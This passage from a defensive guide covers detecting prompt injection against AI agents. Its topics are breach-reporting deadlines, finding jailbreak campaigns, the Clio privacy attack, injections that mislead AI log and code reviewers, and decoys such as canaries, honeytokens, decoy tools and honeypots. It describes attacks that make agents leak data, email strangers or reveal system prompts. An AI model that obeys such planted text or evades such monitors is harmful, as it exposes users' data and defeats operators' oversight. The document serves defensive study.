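The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to personal data being lost, destroyed, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. The hotel agent's emails meet this definition, and so would an injection that made an agent delete customer records, even if no outsider saw them. A failed attempt doesn't count, nor does a compromise that only slants the summary of a news article.

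Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* explains that a controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. European regulators consider a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. An alert alone doesn't normally start the 72 hours, but an operator can't postpone the deadline by leaving alerts unread.

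If the analyst confirms at 11:30 on Tuesday that the mail server delivered the guest's details, the company has until 11:30 on Friday to notify the regulator. Weekends count, so an operator that confirms a breach on a Friday afternoon has until Monday afternoon. The search for other victims may take longer than three days, but the GDPR allows reporting in stages, so the company can report the first guest now and add the other 13 later.

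The company must also tell the guests if the risk to them is high, which is likely here because they could lose money to a fraudster. If an outside firm runs the agent as a processor, that firm has to inform the company without undue delay, and the contract should set a deadline in hours. Every breach belongs in the company's internal records, including those it doesn't have to report.

The 72-hour rule applies until the proposed GDPR reform becomes law. The reform would allow 96 hours and require a report only if a high risk is likely (LexBlog, 2025). Under the reform, the hotel company would have until Saturday at 11:30 and would probably still have to report. It might not have to report an injection that exposed only staff's work email addresses.

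Operators may also have duties under other laws. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that all 50 US states have their own breach notification laws, and that the EU has separate rules for banks and critical infrastructure. According to SCL, the Council of the EU wants each member state to have a single entry point for reports under different EU laws, which could save an operator from reporting the same attack several times.

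### Patterns across requests

The analyst found the second hotel's page only because she searched beyond the session that raised the alert. Anthropic keeps some prompts for 30 days because certain attacks show up only across many requests. Its example is Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance that at least one will work. Anthropic makes the same argument about larger campaigns, such as state-sponsored espionage or data extortion.

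The argument for keeping text for a month is stronger for campaigns than for variations. An operator can catch a burst of variations from one account by comparing each message with those of the past hour. A campaign that runs for weeks across many accounts produces no such burst, so the operator has to compare requests sent far apart in time.

Near-duplicate search finds copies with small changes. A common method splits each text into overlapping runs of five words and measures how many runs two texts share. A 100-word text has 96 such runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of their combined 101 distinct runs, or 90%. Changing every tenth word reduces the overlap to 32%. Comparing every pair among a million texts would take about 500 billion comparisons, so large systems use similarity hashes to pick out likely matches and compare only those.

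To spot a burst, the operator can count near-duplicates per hour, since few customers have a reason to send 80 versions of one message.

The operator can instead use embeddings to find attacks that someone has rewritten or translated. Clustering groups texts with similar embeddings, so an analyst can review 50 groups instead of 10,000 messages. But the groups reflect subject matter, not intent. Students working on the same security exercise may form a tighter cluster than a real campaign, so a cluster is only a reason to investigate.

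Requests can also share a source or a destination. Grouping by source shows which page, sender or file a set of alerts came from. Grouping by destination shows where money or data was meant to go. The destination is often the better clue because an attacker can easily reword an instruction but needs a working bank account or mail domain to profit from it. In the hotel case, the analyst found the second page through the shared domain, although the two texts were worded differently.

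Slow probing doesn't stand out in hourly counts, so an operator can count flags per account over a month instead. Suppose a typical user sends 200 messages a month and the detector wrongly flags 1.3% of them, an average of 2.6 flags. If false alarms are independent, an innocent user will get ten or more flags in about one month in 2,700. With 50,000 such users, about 19 will reach ten every month. The real number will be higher, because a user who works in security will set off the same false alarm repeatedly.

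An analyst should read a user's flagged messages before anyone acts on the number of flags. Changes in the user's behavior over time are more informative than the total. A user who asks which tools the agent has in one session, tries one of them in the next and later tries to get around its limits may be testing the system. To see this pattern, analysts need a stable pseudonymous identifier for each user and a record of flags that is kept longer than the full text of the messages.

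### Clio and what aggregation hides

Looking for patterns means processing many innocent conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns without analysts reading the conversations. A language model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Software then turns the summaries into embeddings and groups them by k-means clustering, which assigns each summary to the nearest of a chosen number of centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps.

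Clio then discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a model does a final check and removes any group whose description contains private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, Clio reconstructed the known categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

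To catch abusers, Anthropic's safety staff run Clio without two of its four privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can also trace the results to accounts. In one run, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. This case supports Anthropic's argument about campaigns, although it involved spam rather than prompt injection.

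Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the team compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations the classifiers had flagged. Groups with high ratings but few flags pointed to missed violations, such as translations of sexually explicit text. Groups with low ratings but many flags pointed to false alarms, which included job applications, security-related programming questions, and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. An operator could make the same comparison with injection scores, but would learn little if the rating model and the detector miss the same attacks.

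Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, and Anthropic staff reviewed every category before sharing it. In a privacy audit by Imperial College London, the testers could not identify any users.

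Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed that this kind of system can leak private information. They planted chats containing prompt injections in a local copy of Clio, alongside artificial medical chats. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the histories they extracted were almost never wrong. Fewer chats were vulnerable when Clio analysed more of them at once.

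Annamalai and colleagues argue that Anthropic's audit does not rule out their attack, because it didn't consider that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could plant conversations to expose a user. Anthropic told them it was exploring better filtering and restricted access. They consider these measures insufficient without a formal privacy guarantee, which they say the URANIA system provides. Such a guarantee limits how much the published results can depend on any one person's data, so it would protect a patient but would also hide a lone attacker equally well.

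Even without a formal guarantee, an investigator who had only aggregates would probably have missed the hotel attack. If the system discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the 14 compromised sessions either disappear or end up in a large group of questions about hotels. Aggregates also leave out the exact wording, the order of events and the address that received the data, so the investigator couldn't tell an attempted attack from a successful one. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare events and cannot prove that something didn't happen.

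Errors in the categories are also hard to notice. In the pilot, Claude answered a researcher's question about each conversation, and a badly worded question could produce misleading categories that nobody could check against the original conversations. Some questions that had worked well on a public set of chats gave misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic also removed or altered categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of each study, but they are the ones other companies' security teams would most want to see.

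### When the model reading the logs is attacked

In *CLIOPATRA*, as in Shah's *LogJack*, the text under analysis attacks the model that reads it. An injection that failed against a support agent may work on the assistant that summarises the agent's alerts, and could make it describe the session as harmless. The Coalition for Secure AI encourages investigators to use AI to summarise evidence, but warns that attackers may target these tools and suggests running them in isolated environments.

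Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) measured how well planted text can mislead a model that reviews code. Cloudflare runs customers' scripts on its network and uses language models to look for abuse. In March 2026 it found scripts with comments meant to convince an AI reviewer that the code was safe. Its researchers added varying amounts of such text to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and had seven models classify them, in 18,400 calls.

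Without the planted text, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average. Detection fell to 53.3% in the range where the text was most effective. It rose to 99% when there was a lot of planted text, because the models treated the repeated assurances as a sign of fraud.

The models did far worse on very long scripts, with or without planted text. If long scripts were more common in the worst range, the planted text may have caused only part of the fall in these averages. All 100 scripts were malicious, so the study didn't measure how often the models would flag harmless ones. A model that flagged any script with many comments would also score close to 99%.

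Cloudflare also left malformed answers out of its figures. Some of the most capable models returned garbled text or refused to answer when given very large amounts of planted text. If an automated system blocks a script only when it receives a clear verdict, these responses could be as useful to an attacker as a wrong answer. Operators should send an item to a person whenever the model's answer is missing or malformed.

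Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the analysis and asking specific questions, such as whether a script is a phishing page. An operator can't remove all untrusted text from a log, since the attack is part of the evidence, but it can limit what a misled model can do. The model should not be able to close alerts, delete records or change accounts. Ordinary code should check facts such as whether the agent emailed an address the user had given, because wording in the log can't change the result.

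### Estimating the attacks that nobody flagged

Detectors and pattern searches can't be used to count the attacks that both missed. An operator can estimate that number by having people review a random sample of unflagged items. If they review 3,000 and find no attacks, some unflagged items may still be attacks, because a small number could easily have fallen outside the sample.

If a share p of unflagged items are attacks, the chance of finding none in 3,000 is (1 − p)^3,000. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

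p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) = 0.000998

The limit is therefore about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, a sample of this size would have contained at least one attack more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of items reviewed gives nearly the same answer. If the reviewers find one attack, the numerator becomes 4.7 and the limit rises to about 1 in 630.

An upper limit of 1 in 1,000 can still mean many missed attacks. In the earlier example of a million inputs, the detector flagged 980 real attacks and left 986,030 inputs unflagged. At that limit, about 984 of the unflagged inputs would be attacks, and the detector's recall would be only 50%. The detector in the example missed 20 attacks and had 98% recall, but a clean sample of 3,000 can't distinguish the two cases. Showing that it missed no more than 20 would take a clean sample of nearly 150,000.

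Reviewers also miss some attacks. If they recognise only 80% of the attacks they read, the limit rises to about 1 in 800. They are likely to do worst on attacks phrased as ordinary requests, such as those in the Instagram case, so they need to see the tool calls and the final effect along with the text. The limit also applies only to the sampled period, since a new campaign could begin the following day.

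Three analysts who each review 60 items a day would need 17 working days to review 3,000, and could do nothing else in that time. They would also be reading the conversations of thousands of innocent people, so the operator should hide names and other details that the reviewers don't need.

Analysts may make better use of the same effort by sampling the actions that could do the most harm. If the agent made 10,000 payment calls that raised no alert, and the analysts review 3,000 of them at random and find no attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that no more than about ten of the 10,000 were attacks. The operator would learn nothing from this about other traffic, so it should also review a smaller sample of that.

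## Decoys placed inside the application

Detectors miss some attacks, and reviewers have time to read only a small sample of what gets through. Decoys, such as fake passwords that no legitimate task should touch, are another way to find compromises. Most work regardless of how the attacker phrased the injection, but they miss the many attacks that never reach them.

| Decoy | Where to put it | What a hit shows | What it misses |
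|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | System prompts and confidential documents | Text from that place has turned up somewhere else | Leaks that paraphrase, translate or encode the text |
| Honeytoken | Files, mailboxes and databases the agent can reach but doesn't need | Someone copied or tried to use a fake credential or record | Attacks that steal something else, or nothing |
| Decoy tool | The agent's tool list | The model tried an action that no task requires | Attacks that misuse real tools |
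| Known-answer check | Between retrieved text and the agent | The text changed what a test model did | Text that misleads the agent but not the test model |

### From fake records to fake tools

Symantec (2003) published an early article on honeytokens, a term Augusto Paes de Barros coined that year on a mailing list. In its main example, a hospital adds a medical record for a "John F. Kennedy" to its database. The hospital has no such patient, so an employee who opens the record is probably snooping. Map-makers had long used the same trick, adding invented towns to catch competitors who copied their maps. The article also suggested planting a different fake login in each executive's email. If a thief tries one of them, the company can tell whose email he read.

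*Rebuff* (Pienaar and Anver, 2023) applied the idea to language models. The open-source tool adds a random string to the prompt and checks whether it appears in the answer. When it does, Rebuff stores an embedding of the user's message to help recognise similar attacks later. The project's page still lists the tool as a prototype, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that its developers archived it in May 2025.

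Decoy tools became possible once OpenAI let developers give its models functions to call. In *Preventing prompt injections with Honeypot functions*, Neuse described sending each user's input to a trial agent first. The trial agent has a trap function that it has no reason to call when the input is ordinary, such as the name of a country. If it calls the function, the software rejects the input before the real agent sees it.

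Later designs put the decoys among the real agent's tools. Beelzebub's *Securing AI Agents with Honeypots* takes this approach. The open-source package HoneyMCP adds fake "ghost tools" to servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. InfoQ's *How CyberArk Protects AI Agents with Instruction Detectors and History-Aware Validation* (2026) lists honeypot actions as one of several layers of defence at the security company CyberArk.

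### Canary strings

To protect a system prompt, the software generates a random string for each session, records which session it belongs to and adds it to the prompt. It then searches every answer and every tool call for the string. If answers reach the user a few words at a time, the software must hold back enough text to recognise a string that arrives in two pieces. A chance match is very unlikely, since Rebuff's default string of eight hexadecimal characters has about 4.3 billion possible values. Longer strings add almost no overhead.

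However, the model may leave the canary string out of its output. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested the canary checks in Rebuff and in Vigil, another open-source detector. They built a document assistant on GPT-3.5 Turbo and collected eleven groups of 1,000 prompts that reliably made it reveal its system prompt. Vigil's check caught none of these leaks, and Rebuff's caught no more than about 1% in any group.

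The model had repeated its instructions without the string. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that it didn't treat the string as part of the instructions, and in Vigil's case it seemed to treat the symbols around the string as marking a comment. They then added a line at the end of the system prompt telling the model that the string was a secret to include only when someone asked for its instructions. With this line, Rebuff's check caught 72% of leaks overall, ranging from 41% to 94% depending on the group.

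Gakh and Bahsi don't give a separate false-positive rate for the improved canary check, but it was at most 1.6%. They tested a combination of detectors that raised an alarm whenever the canary check did, and that combination flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

Newer models may treat canaries differently. Only about 2% of the same prompts worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the study didn't test the canary checks on either. Before relying on a canary, an operator can ask a test copy of its system for the system prompt and check whether the reply contains the canary. The operator should repeat this test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

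A canary string detects a leak only if the model copies the string exactly. If the model paraphrases, translates or encodes its instructions, the string may be missing or altered. Searching answers for sentences from the system prompt would catch leaks that omit the string, but this takes more computation and still fails if the model has transformed the text. The prompt may therefore have leaked even if there has been no hit for months.

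A hit on a decoy in the system prompt usually means that a user got the model to reveal text that should have stayed hidden. The leak may do little damage if the prompt contains no secrets, but it can be an early sign that an attacker is studying the agent before trying something worse.

Canaries in documents need a different rule, because an employee who is allowed to read a contract may ask the agent for its full text. The operator should raise an alert only when the canary string goes somewhere the document shouldn't, such as an outside email address. If each copy has its own string, the operator can also tell which one leaked.

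The search has to cover attachments too. In the log entry traced earlier, the agent emailed a contract to a stranger by passing the mail tool a file number. A canary in the contract would not have appeared in the tool call's arguments, so only a search of the attached file would have found it.

### Honeytokens

A typical honeytoken is a fake database password in a configuration file that the agent can open but doesn't need. The password gives access to nothing, and the database server raises an alert if anyone tries it. The hotel booking company from the previous section could also add a fake guest record with an email address used nowhere else. Any message to that address from outside the company would suggest that someone had copied the guest records.

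Honeytokens can catch some thefts that a search for canary strings would miss. If an injection makes the agent send out a decoy password in encoded form, a text search may not recognise it. But the thief has to decode the password to use it, and the server then receives the original. The disadvantage is that the thief may wait months to try the password, or never try it. Operators can search outgoing text for the token as well as watching for its use.

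A hit on a honeytoken shows that the token leaked, but not how. The thief may have used an injection, stolen a backup or worked for the company. Putting a different token in each file or mailbox narrows down the source. When an agent merely reads a decoy file, the evidence is weaker. *Honeypots for AI Agents* proposes decoys for coding agents with access to credentials, configuration files and command histories on a developer's computer. Such an agent may read these files without any injection.

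Honeytokens work best if an attacker can't tell them from real credentials. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) generated realistic honeytokens by training a simple model for each type of credential to learn which characters tend to follow which. They added random noise to each model's counts of these character sequences to limit how much any one real credential could influence the fakes.

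They also estimated the chance that an attacker who steals one credential at random sets off an alert:

chance of detection = k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here m is the number of real credentials the model can see, k is the number of honeytokens, and β is the share of leaked honeytokens that the detector misses. With two real credentials, six honeytokens and a miss rate of 1%, the chance is 74%. Twelve honeytokens would raise it to 85%.

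The formula fails if the attacker can tell which credential is real, for example because the text beside it names a database in use. But an attacker who takes every credential will almost certainly take a honeytoken. The safest arrangement is to give real credentials only to the software that runs the tools and never show them to the model. Then m is zero, and any credential the model leaks is fake.

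A search for a honeytoken needs a threshold only if it accepts partial or altered copies as well as exact ones. Chauhan and Revankar set theirs by split conformal calibration, which, like the method described earlier for detectors, picks a score that few items in a harmless sample exceed. The false-positive rate holds only if future harmless outputs resemble that sample. In their small test, precision and recall were perfect with and without calibration, so the test can't show whether calibration reduces errors.

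A larger test used attacks from public collections. Canary detection alone caught 30% of them and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. A filter on the input caught 60% but flagged 15% of harmless prompts. Together they caught 82% and still flagged 15% of harmless prompts, so the canaries caught many attacks that the filter missed, with no visible increase in false alarms.

Canaries did much worse against slow leaks, detecting only 6% of 50 invented conversations that gave away a secret a little at a time. The prototype also doesn't check the arguments of tool calls for credentials. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot because many agents use credentials mainly in those arguments. An operator should run the same search on them before each call goes out.

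### Decoy tools

A developer adds a decoy tool the same way as a real one, with a name, a description and a list of inputs. When the agent calls it, the code only records the session, raises an alert and returns an ordinary error message. Before release, the developer should run a large set of normal tasks to check that the agent does not call the decoy.

A decoy tool named "export_all_user_data" may attract an agent that is following a thief's instructions, but a manager's legitimate request could also seem to need it. Agents will call a tool with a more sinister name less often, whether by mistake or because of an injection. HoneyMCP has a language model write decoys to suit the server's subject, which should make them more convincing but probably also easier to call by mistake. For the hotel company, a decoy that exports guest lists would be a poor choice if hotels often ask the agent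 who is arriving that evening.

Prompt-shield, the open-source detector that Munirathinam describes, comes with five decoy tool names, including "admin_shell" and "system_key_dump". It raises an alert if the agent calls one of these tools or if the input mentions one. A mention is much weaker evidence, because a developer who pastes a list of tools into the chat would trigger an alert even if the model did nothing wrong. Operators should record the two separately, treating a mention as a possible attempt and a call as a possible compromise.

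Decoy tools are most useful in agents that read outside text and have powerful real tools, but they miss any attack that needs only the real tools. The injection on the hotel's page, for example, needed only the agent's normal email tool. None of these decoys would have caught it, because the agent had no reason to touch a decoy tool, a fake password or an invented guest, and the email contained no text from the system prompt.

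### Known-answer checks

A known-answer check tests a piece of text, such as a web page or an email, before the agent reads it. The software chooses a random secret and tells a separate test model to repeat the secret and ignore the text that comes after this instruction. If the answer contains the secret, the text passes. If not, the test model may have followed an instruction in the text instead.

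A failed check is evidence only of an attempt, because the real agent has not read the text yet and might have ignored the instruction. The check suits retrieved text better than users' messages, because users are supposed to give instructions, and a test model that follows them is weak evidence of an injection. Harmless documents can also fail the check, since the test model may follow an ordinary request, such as an email asking its reader to reply with a date.

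In tests reported in *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), the standard check wrongly flagged up to 10% of harmless texts, depending on the task. It missed up to 21% of attacks that a program had optimised to succeed. At a 10% false-positive rate, nearly all alerts would be false.

Liu and colleagues reduced both errors by training the test model to be easier to hijack. Such a model is more likely to follow an injected instruction and fail to repeat the secret, which is how the check detects an attack. During training, a program kept adapting the attacks to escape detection. The resulting detector, DataSentinel, had a false-positive rate close to zero in all their experiments and missed at most 7% of existing attacks.

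The improved check works less well if the attacker wants the agent to do its normal task but get the wrong answer. If an agent sorts emails into spam and non-spam, an attacker may only need to make one spam message look innocent, which requires no new instruction. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) also found a structural flaw in known-answer checks, which an attacker who knows about the checks can exploit. Passing such a check therefore doesn't prove that a text is safe, but an operator can use the result as one signal among several. The check also adds a model call for every text it screens.

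### The AgentShield tests

Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, tested decoys inside working agents. Their system has three layers. It combines three decoy tools, five honeytokens (including a fake password and a fake access key), and an allowlist that raises an alarm if the agent sends money, email or web requests to a destination the operator has not approved. Together, the layers add less than 50 milliseconds to each tool call.

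They wrote 176 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. The main test placed 128 of them in each of AgentDojo's four simulated settings, giving 512 runs for each of four models. The other 48 simulated attackers who know about the defence.

| Model | Runs with an alarm | Times decoy tools fired | Times the allowlist fired | Successful attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
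| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 | 117 of 129 (90.7%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 | 125 of 125 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 | Too few to estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 | Too few to estimate |

The system raised alarms on 25.8–36.5% of all attempts. The models ignored most of the attacks, and an agent that ignores an injection never touches a decoy, so the last column is a better measure of how well the system detects compromises.

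However, much of this success came from the allowlist rather than from deception. On GPT-4o-mini, the allowlist fired 120 times and the decoy tools only 15. Across all four models, the totals were 458 and 82. An allowlist is an ordinary security rule that works just as well if everyone knows about it, and it can block a payment as well as report it. An operator that has to choose should probably start with the allowlist, although someone has to keep its approved destinations up to date.

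The paper is inconsistent about which layer fired on Llama. Its results table shows 105 allowlist alarms and no decoy-tool alarms. The accompanying text says that only the honeytokens fired, and another passage says they never fired in the standard tests. The totals don't resolve the contradiction, because 25.8% of 512 runs is 132 alarms, 27 more than the table lists. On GPT-4o-mini, the table's two counts omit at least 47 alarms.

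The number of successful attacks is also unclear. The 100% result for GPT-5-mini is based on 125 successful attacks, but a later comparison in the same paper reports a 0% success rate for that model over 512 runs without a defence. For GPT-4o-mini, the later rate of 10% would mean about 51 successes instead of 129. The two parts of the paper may define success differently. If the first part counted any forbidden destination as a success, the allowlist would have detected those attacks by definition, and the 90.7% and 100% figures would be weak evidence about the detection of other kinds of compromise.

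The system detected all 43 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini when tested with the 48 prompts written for informed attackers. None of the attacks succeeded on GPT-5-mini. On the two open models, 7 of 41 successful attacks escaped detection. Rassul and Rashid wrote these prompts themselves, and attackers who use automated search may do better. The claim that no attacks escaped detection on commercial models rests on 43 cases from a single model, so the true escape rate could be as high as about 7%.

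Agents called decoy tools 87 times across all runs in this test. The paper reports that they did so despite warnings in the injected text, but the total includes attacks that told the agent to use a decoy, so it doesn't show that warnings fail. GPT-5-mini made 52 of the calls, even though no attack on it succeeded. A decoy call can therefore mean that the model started to follow an injection without doing what the attacker wanted.

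Checking actions instead of wording helped with languages other than English. ProtectAI v2, one of the text detectors tested earlier, flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish inputs, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught only about 1% of attacks in any of the three languages. AgentShield's rates varied much less, although on GPT-4o-mini it still raised alarms on 45.3% of English attacks and 34.4% of Kurdish ones.

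Rassul and Rashid also used the alarms as labels to train a second detector, so they didn't have to label runs by hand. It looks at patterns such as how many tools the agent called and whether it gathered data before sending anything. Its F1 score was 0.996 on new runs and 0.990 on models outside its training data. These results cover only compromises in which the agent touched a decoy or broke the allowlist, so they don't show whether the detector would catch attacks that set off no alarm, which would be its main use.

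### How often decoys raise false alarms

Developers of decoys often claim that false alarms are impossible. Munirathinam gives the prompt-shield decoy tool "one hundred percent precision", arguing that no harmless request leads to those names. The evidence is twenty unit tests, which check that the code recognises a decoy call but don't measure how often real agents make such calls by mistake. Neuse concluded that his trap had no false positives after showing one harmless input, the word "Germany".

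Rassul and Rashid measured false alarms and found none in 485 harmless runs on GPT-4o-mini. By their calculation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.79%, or 7,900 false alarms per million sessions. At that rate, if one session in 10,000 were compromised and the system caught 90% of those, there would be about 88 false alarms for every real one. The true rate may be far lower, but confirming that would take more than 485 runs.

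Even that limit is optimistic, because the 485 runs were 97 tasks repeated five times, and an agent that completes a task once without touching a decoy will probably do so again. If the repeats added no information, the effective sample size would be 97 and the limit would rise to 3.8%. The other three models have not been tested this way. All 97 tasks came from a benchmark with clear instructions, while real users make vague requests and change their minds.

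Operators can get a better estimate of the false alarm rate from their own traffic by running the decoys for a few weeks, investigating every hit and counting those with a harmless cause. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 sessions without a false alarm.

Several harmless causes are easy to foresee:

- The model makes a mistake. An agent that can't find a file may try any tool whose description sounds relevant, particularly after a real tool has returned an error.
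- A user is curious. Someone may ask which tools the agent has and then tell it to try each one.
- Someone is testing security. Testers will look for exactly the passwords and tools that decoys imitate.
- Other software touches the decoy. Backup programs and virus scanners open every file, including fake ones.
- An employee is lost. Symantec warned in 2003 that a hit might come from a confused employee looking in the wrong place.

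An analyst can often tell these causes apart by reading the model's input from just before the hit. If a web page contained an instruction to collect passwords, the hit is probably real. If there was no such instruction and the user had asked for a list of guests, the decoy is probably poorly named. A decoy with several harmless hits should get a new name or location, because otherwise analysts will soon start ignoring it.

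### Side effects and rotation

Decoys can change how an agent behaves even if it never uses them. The model reads the definition of every tool in its list, so three decoys of 100 tokens each add 300 tokens to every model call. An agent may also choose the wrong real tool more often when its list contains many similar ones. Rassul and Rashid counted false alarms but did not report whether agents completed fewer tasks with decoys present. An operator can check this by running the same few hundred tasks with and without decoys.

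Customers may notice decoys too. One of AgentShield's decoys is a tool for sending data to an attacker's server. If customers ask a support agent what it can do, the model may mention this tool, which would probably worry them. An instruction to hide the tool might help, but models don't always follow such instructions, so a milder name is probably a better solution.

Putting a different random canary string at the start of each session's prompt can raise costs. Many model providers charge less for a prompt whose beginning is identical to an earlier one, because they can reuse part of the computation. The string should instead go at the end of the system prompt, which is also where Gakh and Bahsi put the version that worked.

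Decoys also become less reliable over time. Developers copy system prompts into bug reports, and employees forward documents that contain canaries. A string that has spread this way will keep causing false alarms. Using a new string for each session avoids most of the problem and shows which session leaked. It makes sense to change honeytokens and decoy tools after a hit, after someone who knows about them leaves, and after the code is accidentally published. Operators should replace default names from open-source packages immediately, since attackers can read the same code.

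The operator should keep watching for old decoy strings and passwords after replacing them, because stolen data may surface months later. This requires a list of where each decoy was and when it was active. The operator must keep the list secret and store it where the agent can't read it. Otherwise, the agent could leak the list, or set off every alarm at once by opening it.

### What to do after a hit

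The software should respond to a decoy call before anyone investigates it. It can return an ordinary error, save the full session and hold any further action that sends, pays or deletes something. If the alarm is false, the only harm is that the user waits for an analyst. Beelzebub recommends a similar sequence of flagging the incident, recording the details, alerting staff and starting a response.

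The software shouldn't suspend the user's account automatically after a decoy hit, because the hit doesn't show who wrote the text the agent followed. An analyst has to find that out, using the same steps as for any other alert. The real tool calls just before the hit matter most, since an agent that tried a fake export tool may already have used a real one.

A honeytoken used from outside the company is more urgent, because it means data has already left. The operator should find out what else was stored beside the token and assume the thief has that too. If a fake password was in a file with three real ones, the operator should change all three before working out how the thief got the file. If personal data was in the same place, the operator may also have to report a breach.

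Finally, the operator can use the hit to improve its detectors, as Rebuff does by storing the message that leaked a canary. An analyst should confirm the attack first, because storing a harmless message would make the system flag every customer who asks something similar.

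## Decoy servers that attackers find on the internet

The decoys described so far sit inside a working application. An operator can also set up a honeypot, a fake system that exists only for attackers to find. It can help the operator learn who probes model servers and chatbots on the open internet, and what they want. It can also help the operator recognise attackers that are language model agents, but only if it gives visitors something to react to.

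### Building a honeypot

Many companies run open models on their own machines with Ollama, a free program that does not ask for a password by default. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, lists nearly 20,000 Ollama servers that anyone can reach. The paper's honeypot, Ollure, imitates such a server by listening on Ollama's usual port, advertising models it doesn't have and answering prompts with prepared text.

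*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a honeypot that imitates 14 services, including Ollama and the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic. InferD answers each prompt with one of 40 to 60 prepared replies and varies small details such as the token count. It records any code or tool call that a visitor sends but never runs it.

A honeypot should be isolated because visitors try to use it to reach other machines. Three senders tried to scan the internal network of Vectoral, a company that runs a network of honeypots, through the honeypots' model-download function, according to Lenhard (2026) in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*. InferD runs all its fake services under one user account, and the machine's firewall drops every new outgoing connection from that account. This protects other systems even if a fake service has a bug. The machine should also hold no real data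 or passwords.

The operator should also test the log before launch. If the honeypot runs in a container, a common way of packaging server software, the usual network settings replace every visitor's address with the container's gateway address. No error appears, but a test request from a known address would reveal the problem. InferD had a different problem. It didn't save the code that visitors sent to its imitation of Jupyter, a tool for running code in a browser, so nobody could analyse it later.

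Prepared answers take little compute and give an attacker no model to hijack, but they can't solve a problem that nobody anticipated. They also arrive faster than a real model's answers would. Elzer and colleagues timed a real Ollama server and added matching delays to the decoy Ollure, including about 53 seconds when a visitor asks for a model that isn't loaded. They then compared a basic version, which gives fixed replies, with a more realistic one that remembers a visitor's changes and can do simple sums. The extra realism added little for counting visitors, since the basic version drew 1,799 addresses and the more realistic one drew 1,859. The median number of requests per address was two for the basic version and three for the more realistic one.

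An operator can put a real model behind the honeypot instead. *Honeyval* (2026) found in tests that honeypots using a language model held most attacking agents much longer than one with fixed rules did, and that these honeypots cost less to run, on average, than the agents attacking them. On the open internet, though, strangers could use such a model for free or make it write something harmful. With a spending limit, that risk may be worth taking to study how attacking agents behave.

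### Who visits exposed model servers

| | InferD | Ollure | Vectoral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | Eight weeks, May to July | 84 days, June to September | Four weeks from late October |
| Size | One server | Four honeypots | 14 honeypots |
| Requests | 24,192 | 290,887 | 426,832 |
| Addresses | 2,342 | 2,793 | 11,312 |
| Requests for model lists, versions or status | At least 64% | 79% | 76.5% |

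Vectoral has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells fraud detection for AI services, and it collected this data to train its own detection models. It shares the full dataset only on request.

The first malicious request reached Vectoral's honeypots within five hours. Within a week, the honeypots were getting visits from 700 to 1,000 different addresses each day. Only about 6% of all addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything. Searches for passwords and configuration files made up 7.5% of requests, and attacks on software that the honeypots didn't run, such as WordPress, made up 6.4%. Attempts to extract a system prompt or make the model ignore its safety rules made up 1.8% of requests and came from 32 addresses.

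Lenhard's figure of 2,161 is doubtful. He gives it both as the number of requests that looked for agent tool servers and as the number of addresses that sent them. He also says these requests were 1.4% of the total, which would be nearly 6,000.

The 6% figure depends on what the honeypot imitates. At least 1,013 of the 2,793 addresses that visited Ollure (36%) sent requests to its main text-generation function. Ollure listens only on Ollama's port, so it probably attracts fewer of the general scanners that search the whole internet for WordPress sites and exposed passwords.

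Many of the prompts tested whether a real model was answering. Simple sums made up about 60% of the requests to Ollure's main generation function, and one client sent Vectoral's honeypots the same sum 6,408 times. The most common family of prompts at Vectoral's honeypots was a riddle whose numbers changed each time, so a prepared answer would fail. These visitors seem to be looking for free computing power. Elzer and colleagues counted only 19 prompts that sought harmful content, such as drug recipes.

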